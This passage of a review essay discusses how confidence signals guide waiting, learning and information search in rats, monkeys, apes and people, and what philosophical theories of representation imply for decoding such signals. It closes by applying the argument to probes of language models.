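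*Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018) points out that a look that can't change the animal's mind is a waste of effort, however much it reveals. The formula also assumes that confidence is accurate. Schulz, Fleming and Dayan (2021), in *Metacognitive Computations for Information Search*, found that a decision maker with less accurate confidence should sometimes search more and sometimes less, depending on how it computes its confidence.

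### Separating confidence from accuracy

People are usually less confident and less accurate on hard stimuli, so someone who looks again at one might be responding to the difficulty alone. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, addressed this problem by making a task hard in two ways. People saw eight colored shapes and judged whether their average color was closer to red or to blue. In one condition the average was near the boundary but the colors were similar, while in the other the average was clearer but the colors varied more.

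People were equally accurate in both conditions but less confident when the shapes varied. When they could ask for more information, 20 people did so more often in that condition, and the result held up in a preregistered replication with 50. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) offers a possible reason for the lower confidence. In nine data sets from the color task, people gave too much weight to shapes that conflicted with their answer, and a varied display tends to contain more of those.

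The 2018 experiment shows that search doesn't depend only on accuracy. It is weaker evidence that search depends on confidence, because people can see that the shapes vary in color and might look again for that reason, without consulting their confidence.

A later experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, analyzed data from 15 people doing the color task. People gained 5 points for a correct final answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and gave up 1 for a second look at an easier version. As in the worked example, a second look improved the expected score only if it raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When a second look was available, people took it 43 percent of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 2 to 94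 percent. As before, they took it more often when the shapes varied, but this time their confidence ratings did not differ detectably between the two conditions. Either the ratings were too noisy to show a difference, or something other than confidence, such as the variety itself, was making people look.

The brain recordings are harder to explain that way. On a quarter of trials, people couldn't look again. The researchers used scalp recordings from these trials to train a decoder to distinguish high confidence from low. They applied it to the other trials, where it predicted better than chance whether the person would ask for another look. The prediction worked from about 0.35 to 0.7 seconds after the first response. The analysis included only trials on which that response was correct, so the decoder wasn't merely detecting mistakes. It still worked after the researchers removed the effects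 of the average color and the variety of the shapes. A decoder trained to tell easy displays from hard ones did not predict whether people would ask to look again.

The timing suggests that people relied on an assessment they made after choosing, but this part of the result is less certain because, in one direct comparison, the decoder did not do significantly better after the response than before it (p = 0.14). Desender and colleagues call the signal "functionally involved" in the decision to look for more information, but recordings alone can't support a claim that strong.

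Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (November 2026) come closer to a causal test in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*. They had 24 people judge whether a faint striped patch was vertical or horizontal and answer by clicking inside a circle. The circle was randomly either large or so small that clicking on it took a precise movement. An earlier experiment with the same method found that precise movements make people more confident without making them more accurate. If confidence guides search, people should therefore look again less often after a precise movement.

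After adjusting for how long the movements took, Loretani and colleagues found that people asked to see the patch again less often with small circles (46 percent of trials) than with large ones (53 percent). Accuracy did not clearly differ overall, although it was lower for small circles at one of the three positions on the screen. The circles appeared only after the stripes had gone, so the ambiguity of the stimulus can't explain the difference. But the experiment did not include confidence ratings, and a demanding movement might have made people less willing to prolong the trial.

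### Why equal doubt can lead to unequal search

In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (2020), Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues tested 370 American adults online, then another 364. The participants judged which of two boxes contained more flickering dots, rated their confidence, and could then buy a second, clearer display for 5 or 20 points. A correct final answer earned 100 points. If the second display had been as informative as the look in the worked example, the best policy would have been to buy it for 5 points whenever confidence was below about 0.86, but for 20 points only when confidence was below about 0.65.

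People bought another look less often when they were more confident and when the price was higher, and more often after a wrong first answer than after a correct one. The difference in dots was fixed for each person at a level that gave about 71 percent accuracy on the first answer, so they couldn't have been deciding by difficulty when to look again.

Schulz and colleagues described each person's behavior with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

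P(search) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · cost))

Here β₀ is the person's general willingness to search, and β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly confidence and cost affect searching. β₁ and β₂ were usually negative. People who scored high on a dogmatism questionnaire had a lower β₀ and a β₁ closer to zero. They were about as accurate and confident as other people in their first answers, but they searched less when unsure and ended up less accurate. The effect was tiny, with dogmatism and search sharing only about 1 percent of their variance, but it suggests that two people with the same confidence can differ in how much they use it.

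Mohr, Ince and Benwell (2024), in *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing*, found a similar gap among 908 people. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident than others but no less accurate, and they did not search more. Older people were less confident and less accurate at first, but they searched more and their final answers improved.

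If everyone applied the same threshold to their confidence, the anxious and depressed participants should have bought too much information. People may instead search when their confidence is lower than usual for them, much as the learning models in the previous section compare confidence with a running average. Mohr and colleagues did not test this.

### Apes and monkeys that check before choosing

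In the standard animal test, an experimenter hides food in one of two or more opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses one. With two tubes, an animal that didn't see the food go in has a 0.5 chance of guessing right, and looking raises that to nearly 1. Looking doesn't help an animal that saw where the food went and remembers.

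Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went, according to Subias and colleagues, and macaques do too. But an animal that simply searched until it found food would also behave this way. Two results count against this explanation. Apes that could use the sound of food rattling in a shaken tube looked less after hearing it. And when looking took more effort, apes made fewer unnecessary looks but kept making useful ones.

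The animal may also look because nothing else is competing for its attention. An ape that knows where the food is is strongly drawn to that tube, but without that knowledge it may bend down to look by default. If so, tastier food should strengthen the attraction and reduce looking. In the one published test with great apes that Subias and colleagues know of, tastier food instead led to more unnecessary looks, though they caution that apes may enjoy looking at good food.

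These tests detect ignorance more than doubt. An ape that never saw the food could search because it has no memory of where the food is, without estimating the probability that any choice is correct. An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, which Subias and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing decision confidence. Chimpanzees first chose between two boxes containing rewards of different sizes. The experimenters then rotated the boxes so that the chimpanzees saw the rewards through lenses that made them look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees tended to peek in from the top before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

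Capuchin monkeys appear to search without knowing what they need to find. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, gave nine monkeys a choice of three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup had food in both compartments and the others had food in only one. A monkey could stand up to see into the upper compartments or crouch to look through a clear shelf into the lower ones. In another experiment, sixteen monkeys had to find the only one of four cups that contained food and had no lid. They could see the lids by standing up and the food by crouching.

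The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque or covered than when they could see everything. But they didn't reliably crouch when the missing information was below or stand when it was above. Peeking the right way didn't significantly improve their choices either. In the four-cup experiment, they chose correctly on 38 percent of trials when they peeked the right way and 34 percent when they didn't, where chance was 25 percent.

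A confidence signal could produce this pattern, but a single number for how likely a choice is to be correct would only help the monkey decide whether to search. To choose the right place to search, the monkey would also need to represent what it doesn't know about each cup.

A simpler explanation is that opaque cups prompt peeking. Every monkey had completed its sessions with visible contents before starting those with hidden contents, so the opaque cups were also newer. In a follow-up with the opaque cups, Jordan and colleagues kept the monkeys too far away to peek until all the food was in place. How often the monkeys then peeked did not depend significantly on whether they had watched none, some or all of the food go in. They may have forgotten some of what they saw, which would be a good reason to check. But the result makes it hard to conclude that they searched because they lacked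 knowledge rather than because of how the cups looked.

### Parietal neurons and the expected use of a look

Activity in the lateral intraparietal area carries information about whether a monkey's decision is correct. Neurons there also respond to how useful an eye movement is likely to be. Horan, Daddaoua and Gottlieb (2019), in *Parietal neurons encode information sampling based on decision uncertainty*, recorded from 87 of these neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey moved its eyes to a patch of dots. The dots then drifted toward one of two targets, and the monkey got juice for looking at that target. In some blocks of trials, either target could be correct, so the monkey needed the dots to choose. In other blocks, the same target was correct on every trial, so the dots only confirmed what the monkey already knew.

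About 39 percent of the neurons fired differently in the two kinds of block while the monkey prepared to look at the dots, and most of those fired more when the dots would be informative. On occasional trials when the dots stayed still, the monkeys chose correctly 49 percent of the time in the informative blocks and 93 percent in the other blocks. The motion therefore helped them much more in the informative blocks.

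However, these neurons did not follow the value of information. The large reward was three times the small one, so an informative look should have been worth about three times as much when the reward was large. But the neurons tended to fire more before small rewards, and reward size did not change the effect of informativeness. Their activity fits better with the expected reduction in uncertainty, regardless of what that reduction is worth. In sessions where the neurons distinguished the blocks more strongly, the monkeys also made better use of their time looking at the dots.

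The experiment is weaker evidence about whether doubt *causes* search, because the monkeys had to look at the dots on every trial. A shape on the screen also showed which kind of block they were in. Their uncertainty came from the rules of the block, which they had learned through long practice, rather than from doubt about a particular judgment.

### Wanting news that changes nothing

Animals also seek information that can't improve their choices. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two monkeys chose between two colored targets. Either choice led to a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative target about 80 percent of the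 time, and the other monkey chose it almost always.

The formula gives this information a value of zero because it can't change the reward. The monkeys still preferred to find out sooner when a later symbol always announced the size of the drink well in advance, so they weren't just using the information to get ready to drink. Many of the 47 recorded dopamine neurons became more active when the informative target appeared and less active when only the random one was available. They responded as if the information were itself a reward, signaling a prediction error when the monkey's chance of getting it rose or fell.

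The monkey was uncertain only about what would happen next. Neither target was right or wrong, so the task did not involve decision confidence.

Researchers disagree about why animals want this kind of news. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review two main explanations. Animals may dislike uncertainty and treat its removal as a reward. Alternatively, a signal of a large reward may become attractive through ordinary conditioning, while a signal of bad news does little to deter the animal. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much reward as the other. But pigeons seem uninterested in signals that indicate only bad outcomes, which fits the conditioning account better. Rats, however, prefer the informative option even without a conspicuous signal for good news.

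Uncertainty and the prospect of good news may both motivate an animal to seek information at the same time. Li, Daddaoua and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, found that the two independently affected parietal neurons in monkeys, but that only the effect of uncertainty was consistently related to behavior.

A person who asks for a second look may partly want to find out whether the first answer was right, which complicates the study of doubt. Requiring people to give up some reward for the look helps only to a point, since starlings and pigeons give up food for information they can't use. A better test would be to offer the same look after the answer is final. People should then ask for it only if they are curious, because they can no longer correct themselves.

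### Doubt or a learned response to ambiguity

An animal could also search at the right times because it has learned which stimuli are worth a second look. It might peek whenever a cup is opaque, or look twice at any display of mixed colors. This would explain most of the capuchin results and could explain the 2018 experiment with colored shapes. It also fits the parietal recordings, where the monkeys could learn from the shape on the screen whether the dots would matter.

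The difficulty of the stimulus can't easily explain why people search more after errors than after correct answers when the stimulus is equally hard. Schulz and colleagues and Loretani and colleagues both found this difference. Loretani's participants looked again after 60 percent of errors and 46 percent of correct answers. As with the rats that waited longer when they were right, something about the individual trial must have guided them. The stimulus also can't easily explain the effect of precise movements, or the confidence decoder's success after the researchers had removed the effects of difficulty.

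People could still have learned to look again when their *internal* reading of the stimulus falls close to the boundary, just as the rats in the odor task could have learned how often each reading leads to a reward. But that habit would itself use a confidence signal, because the reading's distance from the boundary varies with confidence. Researchers could test whether the signal is more general by teaching an animal to give something up for a second look at one kind of stimulus, then seeing whether it immediately does so at the right times with another kind.

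Subias and colleagues describe an argument by Carruthers and Williams that animals search for information because ignorance makes them curious and uncertainty makes them anxious. Such an animal could be using a confidence signal without knowing that it is unsure, because the signal could work by making the animal more anxious as its confidence falls.

The tube and cup tests can't compare search after right and wrong choices, because the animal looks before it chooses. The odor task could be adapted to let a rat that has just picked a port spend time on another sniff and then switch ports. If the rat sniffed again more often after errors than after correct choices on the same mixture, its search would depend on more than the odor. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, which rats need for confidence-based waiting, would then show whether they also need it for confidence-based search.

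## What it takes for a signal to have a consumer

Silencing a brain region can show that an animal needs the region for some behavior. Silencing alone doesn't show that activity there represents the probability that a choice is correct, or that anything in the animal uses it that way. Philosophers have long asked more generally what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Their theories differ mainly in whether they give more weight to the state's causes or its effects.

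### What makes a state represent something

Smoke from a window correlates with a fire in the house, and firing in certain OFC neurons correlates with the rat having chosen the right port. The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it correlates with, but every state correlates with many things. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states, such as its causes, so the best correlate can't be what it represents. A weak correlation can matter more, since an animal may do well to flee at a sign that only slightly raises the chance of a predator.

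The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a strict definition of information. Given the background conditions, a state R carries information about a state of affairs S if

P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) < 1

*Informational Theories of Content* describes two problems with the view that a state carries the information that S only if it guarantees S. Hardly anything in nature guarantees anything else, and a state that guarantees S can never be wrong about S. In the odor task, choices with a reading of 59 are correct 69 percent of the time, so by this standard the reading doesn't carry the information that the choice was correct.

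Dretske later added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Something can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. Learning can create such functions. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on the right. An animal sees the light, reaches to the right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to do so again. The internal state caused by the light now controls the reach *because* that state occurred when there was a peanut on the right, and in Dretske's theory this is why it represents a peanut there.

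It can be hard to tell which function a state has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses Dretske's example of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down into mud with little oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up to their death, the internal magnets still correctly indicate the local magnetic field but fail to indicate the right kind of mud. The magnets' history is consistent with either function. A rat's confidence signal has the same ambiguity. Throughout training, readings far from the boundary went with correct choices, and correct choices went with water, so the signal could have acquired the function of indicating a reading far from the boundary, a correct choice, or water.

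Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to what happens after the state occurs. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and its movements vary with the direction and distance of the food. The bees that watch the dance and fly off accordingly are its consumers. They only have to react differently to different forms of the dance and need not understand it. If two seconds of waggling sends them 400 meters toward the sun, the flight succeeds when there is nectar at that spot, and natural selection favored earlier bees because flights like this succeeded. The dance therefore represents nectar at that spot. More generally, a state represents the condition that must hold for its consumer's response to succeed in the way it has in the past.

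Under this theory, we can use the rat's waiting time to work out what a confidence signal represents. In the earlier example, the best wait at a confidence of 0.9 was 5.4 seconds, so a state that makes the rat wait that long would represent a 0.9 chance of being correct. A single trial can't show whether that representation is accurate. But if the rat waited that long on 100 trials and had chosen correctly on only 60 of them, the state would have misrepresented the rat's chances.

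The consumer may still need the signal to represent something other than confidence. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. Millikan holds that the state in the frog's visual system represents frog food, because snapping helps the frog only when there is food. Karen Neander, who puts more weight on causes, holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual system evolved to respond to those features and can't detect nutrition. By similar reasoning, the rat's signal might represent that water is likely, which is what the rat needs, or that the odor reading was far from the boundary, which is what produces the signal. Confidence, the chance that the rat chose correctly, is a third possibility somewhere between these two. Two people could therefore agree on everything the neurons do and still disagree about whether the neurons represent confidence.

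Shea's theory does not require consumers. A brain may have no single subsystem that turns a set of representations into behavior, because connections run forward, backward and sideways, and many signals affect each action. Shea asks instead whether an internal state's correlation with a feature of the environment helps to explain the system's success. The system must produce some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, and natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to survival must have stabilized that outcome. As Egan summarizes the theory, an internal state is a representation if it correlates with relevant features of the environment, or mirrors their structure, and if processing it is crucial to the system's performance.

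Rats that wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to be right fit Shea's description well. They do this after both odors and sounds, they learned it through training, and the correlation between activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and accuracy helps explain how they do it. Some critics find Shea's requirements too weak. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes meets the requirement for a range of inputs, though only barely.

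The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Shea cites on the difficulty of finding consumers in the brain, is more skeptical. Cao argues that a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to use them to get rewards from its environment and have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron has little of this ability or flexibility. On this view, only the whole organism could receive information about the outside world, and any group of neurons would make a small contribution. If Cao is right, it would be a mistake to look for a cell that interprets the OFC's signal. But the waiting experiments don't depend on finding one, because they measure how the whole animal's behavior depends on the signal.

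### Prediction errors as representations of representations

Whether the response to a signal succeeds can also depend on the accuracy of another representation. Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) argues that dopamine signals work this way. A positive prediction error leads the brain to raise its estimate of an action's value, which is an improvement only if the estimate was too low. The response's success therefore depends on the estimate as well as the reward. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* says that, on this view, the error signal indicates that an estimate of expected reward is inaccurate.

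For this to be a representation of a representation, the signal must concern what the estimate represents and not just its physical form. Saying that a thermometer reads two degrees too low describes how well it represents the temperature, while saying that it has a glass tube only describes an object. Shea claims that a prediction error is like the remark about the reading.

Perceptual uncertainty makes the claim harder to assess. Even an animal that has learned exactly what a correct choice is worth gets a positive prediction error when a doubtful choice earns a reward. If it then raises its estimate of that value, the estimate becomes less accurate, although such errors cancel out over many trials. Millikan's theory allows for a signal that is often wrong. The signal's meaning depends on the condition that held when responding to it helped, even if it rarely helped. Similarly, sperm cells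 have the function of fertilizing an egg, though almost none do.

Shea's argument is only as strong as the theory that a signal's content is fixed by what its consumer needs. Without that theory, the signal could still be only about the world, representing a reward as better than usual. The same drop of water produces a larger error after a hard choice than after an easy one, which shows that the signal depends on a prediction. But it could depend on the prediction without being about it, just as the reading on an old meter can depend on its battery without being about the battery. Shea's argument also doesn't imply that a rat has thoughts about its own predictions, because the process that adjusts the estimate only has to respond to the error in the right way.

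### Four conditions and how to test them

Together these theories suggest four increasingly demanding conditions for saying that an animal has a confidence signal and uses it as one.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| An observer can recover the animal's confidence from the state | Decoding |
| Changing the state changes the animal's behavior | Inactivation or stimulation |
| Behavior changes as it should if the state stood for the chance of being correct | Stimulation with several measures of behavior; mediation analysis |
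| Learning or selection shaped the state because of this use | Recording during training |

The second condition is easier to meet than it may sound. Releasing serotonin in a mouse's OFC makes it wait longer, but anything that made the mouse hungrier or less restless might do the same. The effects show that an animal treats a state as confidence only if they follow a particular pattern.

Suppose a researcher could stimulate a rat's confidence neurons after a hard choice, raising their activity from the level that goes with a confidence of 0.6 to the level for 0.9. The formulas for waiting, learning and search each predict an effect. The next table uses the figures from the earlier examples to compare these effects with what would happen if the stimulation instead made the rat expect a 50% larger reward or value its time a third less.

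| Effect of stimulation | Best wait | Prediction error after a reward | Net value of a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 s | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Higher confidence | 5.4 s | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Larger expected reward | 3.4 s | 0.28 | 0.275 |
| More patience | 3.4 s | 0.52 | 0.15 |

All three changes make the rat wait longer, so a longer wait alone doesn't show which one occurred. The dopamine response to the reward would rule out patience, but it would be the same for higher confidence and a larger expected reward, because both raise the predicted value from 0.48 to 0.72. Those two should affect search differently. A more confident rat has less reason to look again, while a rat that expects more water has more to lose from a mistake and should look again more readily. An experiment that measured waiting and search in the same animals could therefore distinguish confidence from expected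 reward without varying the size of the water drop.

Where stimulation isn't possible, mediation analysis can test whether a recorded signal accounts for the effect of the evidence on behavior. Let E be the clarity of the stimulus, S the strength of the signal and W the waiting time. The researcher fits two equations to the trials:

S = aE + noise

W = c′E + bS + noise

Here a is the effect of clarity on the signal, b is the effect of the signal on waiting at a given level of clarity, and c′ is the remaining effect of clarity on waiting. The total effect of clarity on waiting is c′ + ab. Suppose each step up in clarity adds 4 spikes per second to the signal and 2 seconds to the wait. If each additional spike per second is associated with 0.4 more seconds of waiting at the same clarity, then ab is 1.6 and c′ is 0.4, so the signal would account for four fifths of the total effect.

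Mediation analysis is better evidence than decoding because it connects the signal to what the animal did on the same trial. But it assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the signal and the wait. If a different region controls the wait and the recorded neurons only follow that region, the equations can give the same results as if the recorded neurons controlled the wait. Mediation analysis is most convincing when a separate experiment has changed the signal directly.

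The final condition concerns history, so testing it requires watching the signal develop. Researchers could record from OFC before a rat learns the odor task and during training, then change the rules so that waiting longer after confident choices no longer brings more reward. If the neurons start to influence waiting only when this brings more reward, and stop when it no longer does, learning has created the use. Even this might show only that learning shaped the consumer. The signal could have already existed for some other reason, so the study would also have to show that the signal changed. Dopamine recordings from mice that were still learning their task show that such a study is feasible, though they don't show how the mice came to use confidence. Natural selection is harder to study because researchers can't record from the animal's ancestors.

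A state can have the right history and fail the other tests. After a brain injury, a rat's confidence signal might no longer reach whatever controls waiting, even though years of successful use had shaped it. In principle, a state could also pass the other tests without the history. Philosophers imagine Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. A copy of a trained rat created this way would behave just like the original in every stimulation experiment. Theories based on history imply that its states represent nothing, which many people find hard to believe. Shea points out that such a creature would start to acquire a history as soon as it acted and learned from the results. For anyone studying real rats, the example matters mainly because it separates the question of what a signal does now from the question of why it came to do it, which experiments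 answer in different ways.

### The dispute over decoding

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as evidence of representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They trace its appeal to linear decoders, which compute weighted sums of neural activity. Other neurons could compute the same sums, so whatever a linear decoder extracts seems to be available to the brain as well.

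Ritchie and colleagues call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because the decoders use any difference that separates two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-imaging study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from MT, the area that specializes in motion. The higher accuracy in primary visual cortex may come from an incidental bias in how its responses are arranged. Failure to decode can also mislead. Some patches of monkey cortex contain neurons that strongly distinguish one face from another, yet decoders applied to brain scans of those patches couldn't tell the faces apart.

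A link with behavior helps show that the brain uses a signal. In another imaging study, researchers could decode the category of a shape from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. The decoding was better when people answered correctly, but only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that their answers depended on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues don't think this is enough either, because a region can carry information that correlates with what another region uses. The same objection applies to recordings that predict how long a rat will wait or whether a person will ask for another look.

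The two sides disagree less about what representation is than the argument suggests. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), who favor studying the brain through encoding and decoding, say that neural activity represents something if its function is to convey information to downstream regions that use it to produce successful behavior. This definition is close to Millikan's and includes a consumer. Decoding can show that the information is present. The two sides still disagree about how much this should raise one's confidence that a downstream region uses it.

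Part of the confusion comes from the word "representation". Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, separates several meanings, including activity that varies with something of interest and a state that carries information for a user. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery concluded from a survey that researchers use the term in an unclear and confused way, according to Brain Inspired's *Representations in Minds and Brains*. The two later suggested that some looseness may help people from different fields talk to each other. Baker, Lange and Richmond (2026) continue the debate in *Use and usability*, which examines concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science.

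Using "represent" loosely does some harm when discussing confidence signals, because "these neurons represent confidence" can mean either that an experimenter can estimate the animal's confidence from their activity or that the animal relies on them to judge its chances. The evidence for the first claim is usually much better.

### Confidence in monkeys that never reported it

The parietal recordings that Zylberberg and Shadlen analyzed are a good test because they provide about as strong a case as decoding alone can. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and looked at one of two targets whenever they were ready. Zylberberg and Shadlen selected neurons that stay active while a monkey plans to look at a particular target. They counted each neuron's spikes between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved, then trained a linear decoder to predict from these counts whether the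 choice was correct.

Given one correct and one wrong choice, the decoder rated the correct one higher 72 percent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.72). Chance is 50 percent, and a decoder that used only the monkey's gaze position reached 57 percent.

This was surprising because the average activity of these neurons reaches about the same level just before every such choice, whether easy or hard. The information is in the differences between neurons. Some fire more after strong motion and quick decisions, and others fire more after slow decisions. The average activity of each group, just two numbers per trial, predicted accuracy as well as the activity of all the neurons together.

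Nobody had trained the monkeys to report their confidence, and the task gave them no way to show it. Zylberberg and Shadlen write that the presence of the information "does not imply that the monkey exploits it". They give three reasons to think it might be used: a simple linear decoder was enough to extract the information, the decoded values behaved like human confidence, and the neurons carried the information while they were sending other areas a signal about where to look.

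A linear decoder is stronger evidence here than in brain imaging that a downstream cell could read the signal. Each measurement in a scan combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, and no cell receives that combined signal as its input. A downstream cell could receive spikes from the neurons that Zylberberg and Shadlen recorded. It could also learn the right weights, because the monkeys got a reward for each correct choice, and a cell that learned to predict the reward from these neurons would end up with weights much like the decoder's.

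The resemblance to human confidence is less persuasive. Zylberberg and Shadlen divided the decoded values into high and low, in the same proportions as one group of people had reported. Like the people's reports, the values rose with the strength of the motion and fell with the time taken to decide. In data from two other monkeys, they were also higher when a monkey chose the direction that was more common in that block of trials. But all three factors predict whether a choice is correct, so any good estimate of accuracy should vary with them, including one that only the researchers ever compute.

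So the recordings meet the first condition, and the others remain untested. The data would help with a test, because the weights that best predict whether a choice is correct differ from those that best predict which target the monkey chooses. Their cosine similarity averages 0.25 in absolute value, where 1 would mean they lie along the same line and 0 that they are unrelated. In principle, a researcher could push the activity in the direction that raises decoded confidence while hardly affecting the choice. If the monkey then had to wait for its reward, it should wait longer. This would take much finer control than silencing a whole region, because the neurons that matter for confidence and for choice are mixed together.

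### Outside readers, copies and misreadings

Suppose a researcher connected the decoder to a computer that showed the monkey an easier display whenever its decoded confidence was low. Brain-machine interfaces work similarly, decoding neural activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Changing the activity of the monkey's parietal neurons would now change the display, and therefore how well the monkey did. The combined system of monkey and computer would have a consumer for the signal, but the monkey alone might have none, and this effect would disappear once the researcher unplugged the computer. To test whether the monkey itself has a consumer, the researcher has to change the neurons' activity with the decoder disconnected.

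The setup could eventually give the monkey a use for the signal. If easier displays led to more juice, the monkey might learn to produce the activity that triggered them. Learning would then have shaped that activity because of its effects, but the relevant effect would be getting an easier display, not tracking the chance of being correct. The monkey could produce the activity even when it was sure of its choice, and the decoder would stop measuring confidence.

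Redundant copies of a signal can also mislead a researcher who silences one region at a time. Imagine that two regions, A and B, carry the same confidence signal, but only A affects how long an animal waits. A decoder works equally well on both, and both predict the wait. Silencing B changes nothing, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the wait doesn't depend on B. Now imagine that either region can control the wait on its own. Silencing just A or just B changes nothing, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the wait depends on neither.

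Silencing both regions at once would reveal the mistake, but making their signals differ would be more informative. Suppose stimulation raised the signal in A to the level for a confidence of 0.9 while B stayed at the level for 0.6. The waiting formula predicts a wait of 5.4 seconds if only A matters, 2.7 if only B does, and about 4 if they have equal influence. In rats, silencing either OFC or the anterior cingulate cortex weakened the link between waiting and the evidence, so neither region can be a complete backup for the other. A possible backup is more of a concern when silencing has no effect, as when researchers silenced the mPFC on one side of a mouse's brain and its current choices didn't change.

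A signal can also carry information about confidence while its consumer uses it for something else. Some of the parietal neurons fire more after slow decisions. Slow decisions are more often wrong, so these neurons carry information about accuracy, but another part of the brain could be using them to keep track of time. Silencing them would change the animal's behavior, and their activity might pass a mediation analysis, because time and confidence usually change together. To tell the two uses apart, a researcher would have to separate time from confidence, for example by starting some trials with faint dots that later become clear, so that decisions are slow but accurate. An animal that uses the neurons to judge its chances of being right should learn to stop treating slowness as a sign of error, while one that uses them as a clock would still treat these decisions as slow.

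In the experiments described so far, expected reward is the signal most likely to be mistaken for confidence. In mice, learning seems to use the mPFC signal as predicted value, which depends only partly on confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen couldn't separate confidence from expected reward either, because their monkeys had more reason to expect juice when they were more likely to be right. The researchers suggest recording from many neurons in tasks that vary reward size independently of difficulty. An earlier study of this kind, by Fan and colleagues, found signals related to both accuracy and expected reward in the caudate (part of the striatum) and in the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements.

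## Whether a consumer should be required: the argument and its objections

Zylberberg and Shadlen could estimate from a monkey's neurons whether its choice was correct, but they couldn't tell whether the monkey used that information. Researchers who train a linear probe on a language model are in much the same position. Whether the activity that the probe reads is comparable to an animal's confidence is a further question, and one argument for requiring a consumer goes like this:

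1. Calling an animal's neural state a confidence signal helps to explain how the animal waits, learns or searches.
2. A state that nothing in the system reads explains none of this.
3. A state in a language model is analogous to an animal's confidence signal only if it does the same explanatory work.
4. So a state in a language model is analogous to an animal's confidence signal only if something in the model reads it.

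The evidence for premise 1 is good. In the odor task, rats wait longer after correct choices than after errors on the same mixture. A signal that varies with the chance of being correct explains this difference, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex shrinks the difference.

Premise 2 needs more care, because an unread state can still predict behavior. Suppose a model gets 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and declines to answer 10 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones. Some internal state is low on 90 percent of the hard questions and 10 percent of the easy ones, but nothing reads it. The model will decline 55 percent of the questions on which the state is low and only 15 percent of those on which it is high. Yet if a researcher forced the state to be low on every question, or high on every question, the model would decline 35 percent of them either way:

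P(decline | do(state = low)) = P(decline | do(state = high)) = 0.35

Here "do" means the researcher sets the state instead of just observing it. Question difficulty explains both the state and the refusals. The state explains only why an observer can predict the refusals.

The argument depends most on premise 3. "The same explanatory work" has to mean explaining what a system does about the risk of being wrong, such as declining to answer, checking its work or looking something up. It can't mean explaining the same behavior, because a language model doesn't wait for water. Someone with other aims could reject this premise. Baker and colleagues distinguish between treating representations as information, as usable information and as information that the system uses, and stress that each approach suits a different kind of research. A company that wants to flag doubtful answers needs only a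 probe that works, whether or not the model uses the same information, but that company doesn't need the comparison with animals either. The premise seems reasonable for anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does.

A related objection is that the argument holds models to a higher standard than animals, since neuroscientists often talk about confidence neurons based on recordings alone. The fair response is to apply the same standard to both, which means the signal in the monkeys' parietal neurons is also only a candidate confidence signal until someone shows that the monkeys use it.

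### Use as a condition for representation and belief

Philosophers have already proposed similar conditions for language models. *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a model's activity to represent a feature of a text, such as whether a noun is plural. The activity must carry information about the feature, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the feature.

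The condition of use is fairly easy to test in the case of grammar. After the word "People", a model will probably give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the model's activity so that it represents "People" as singular, "is" should become more likely.

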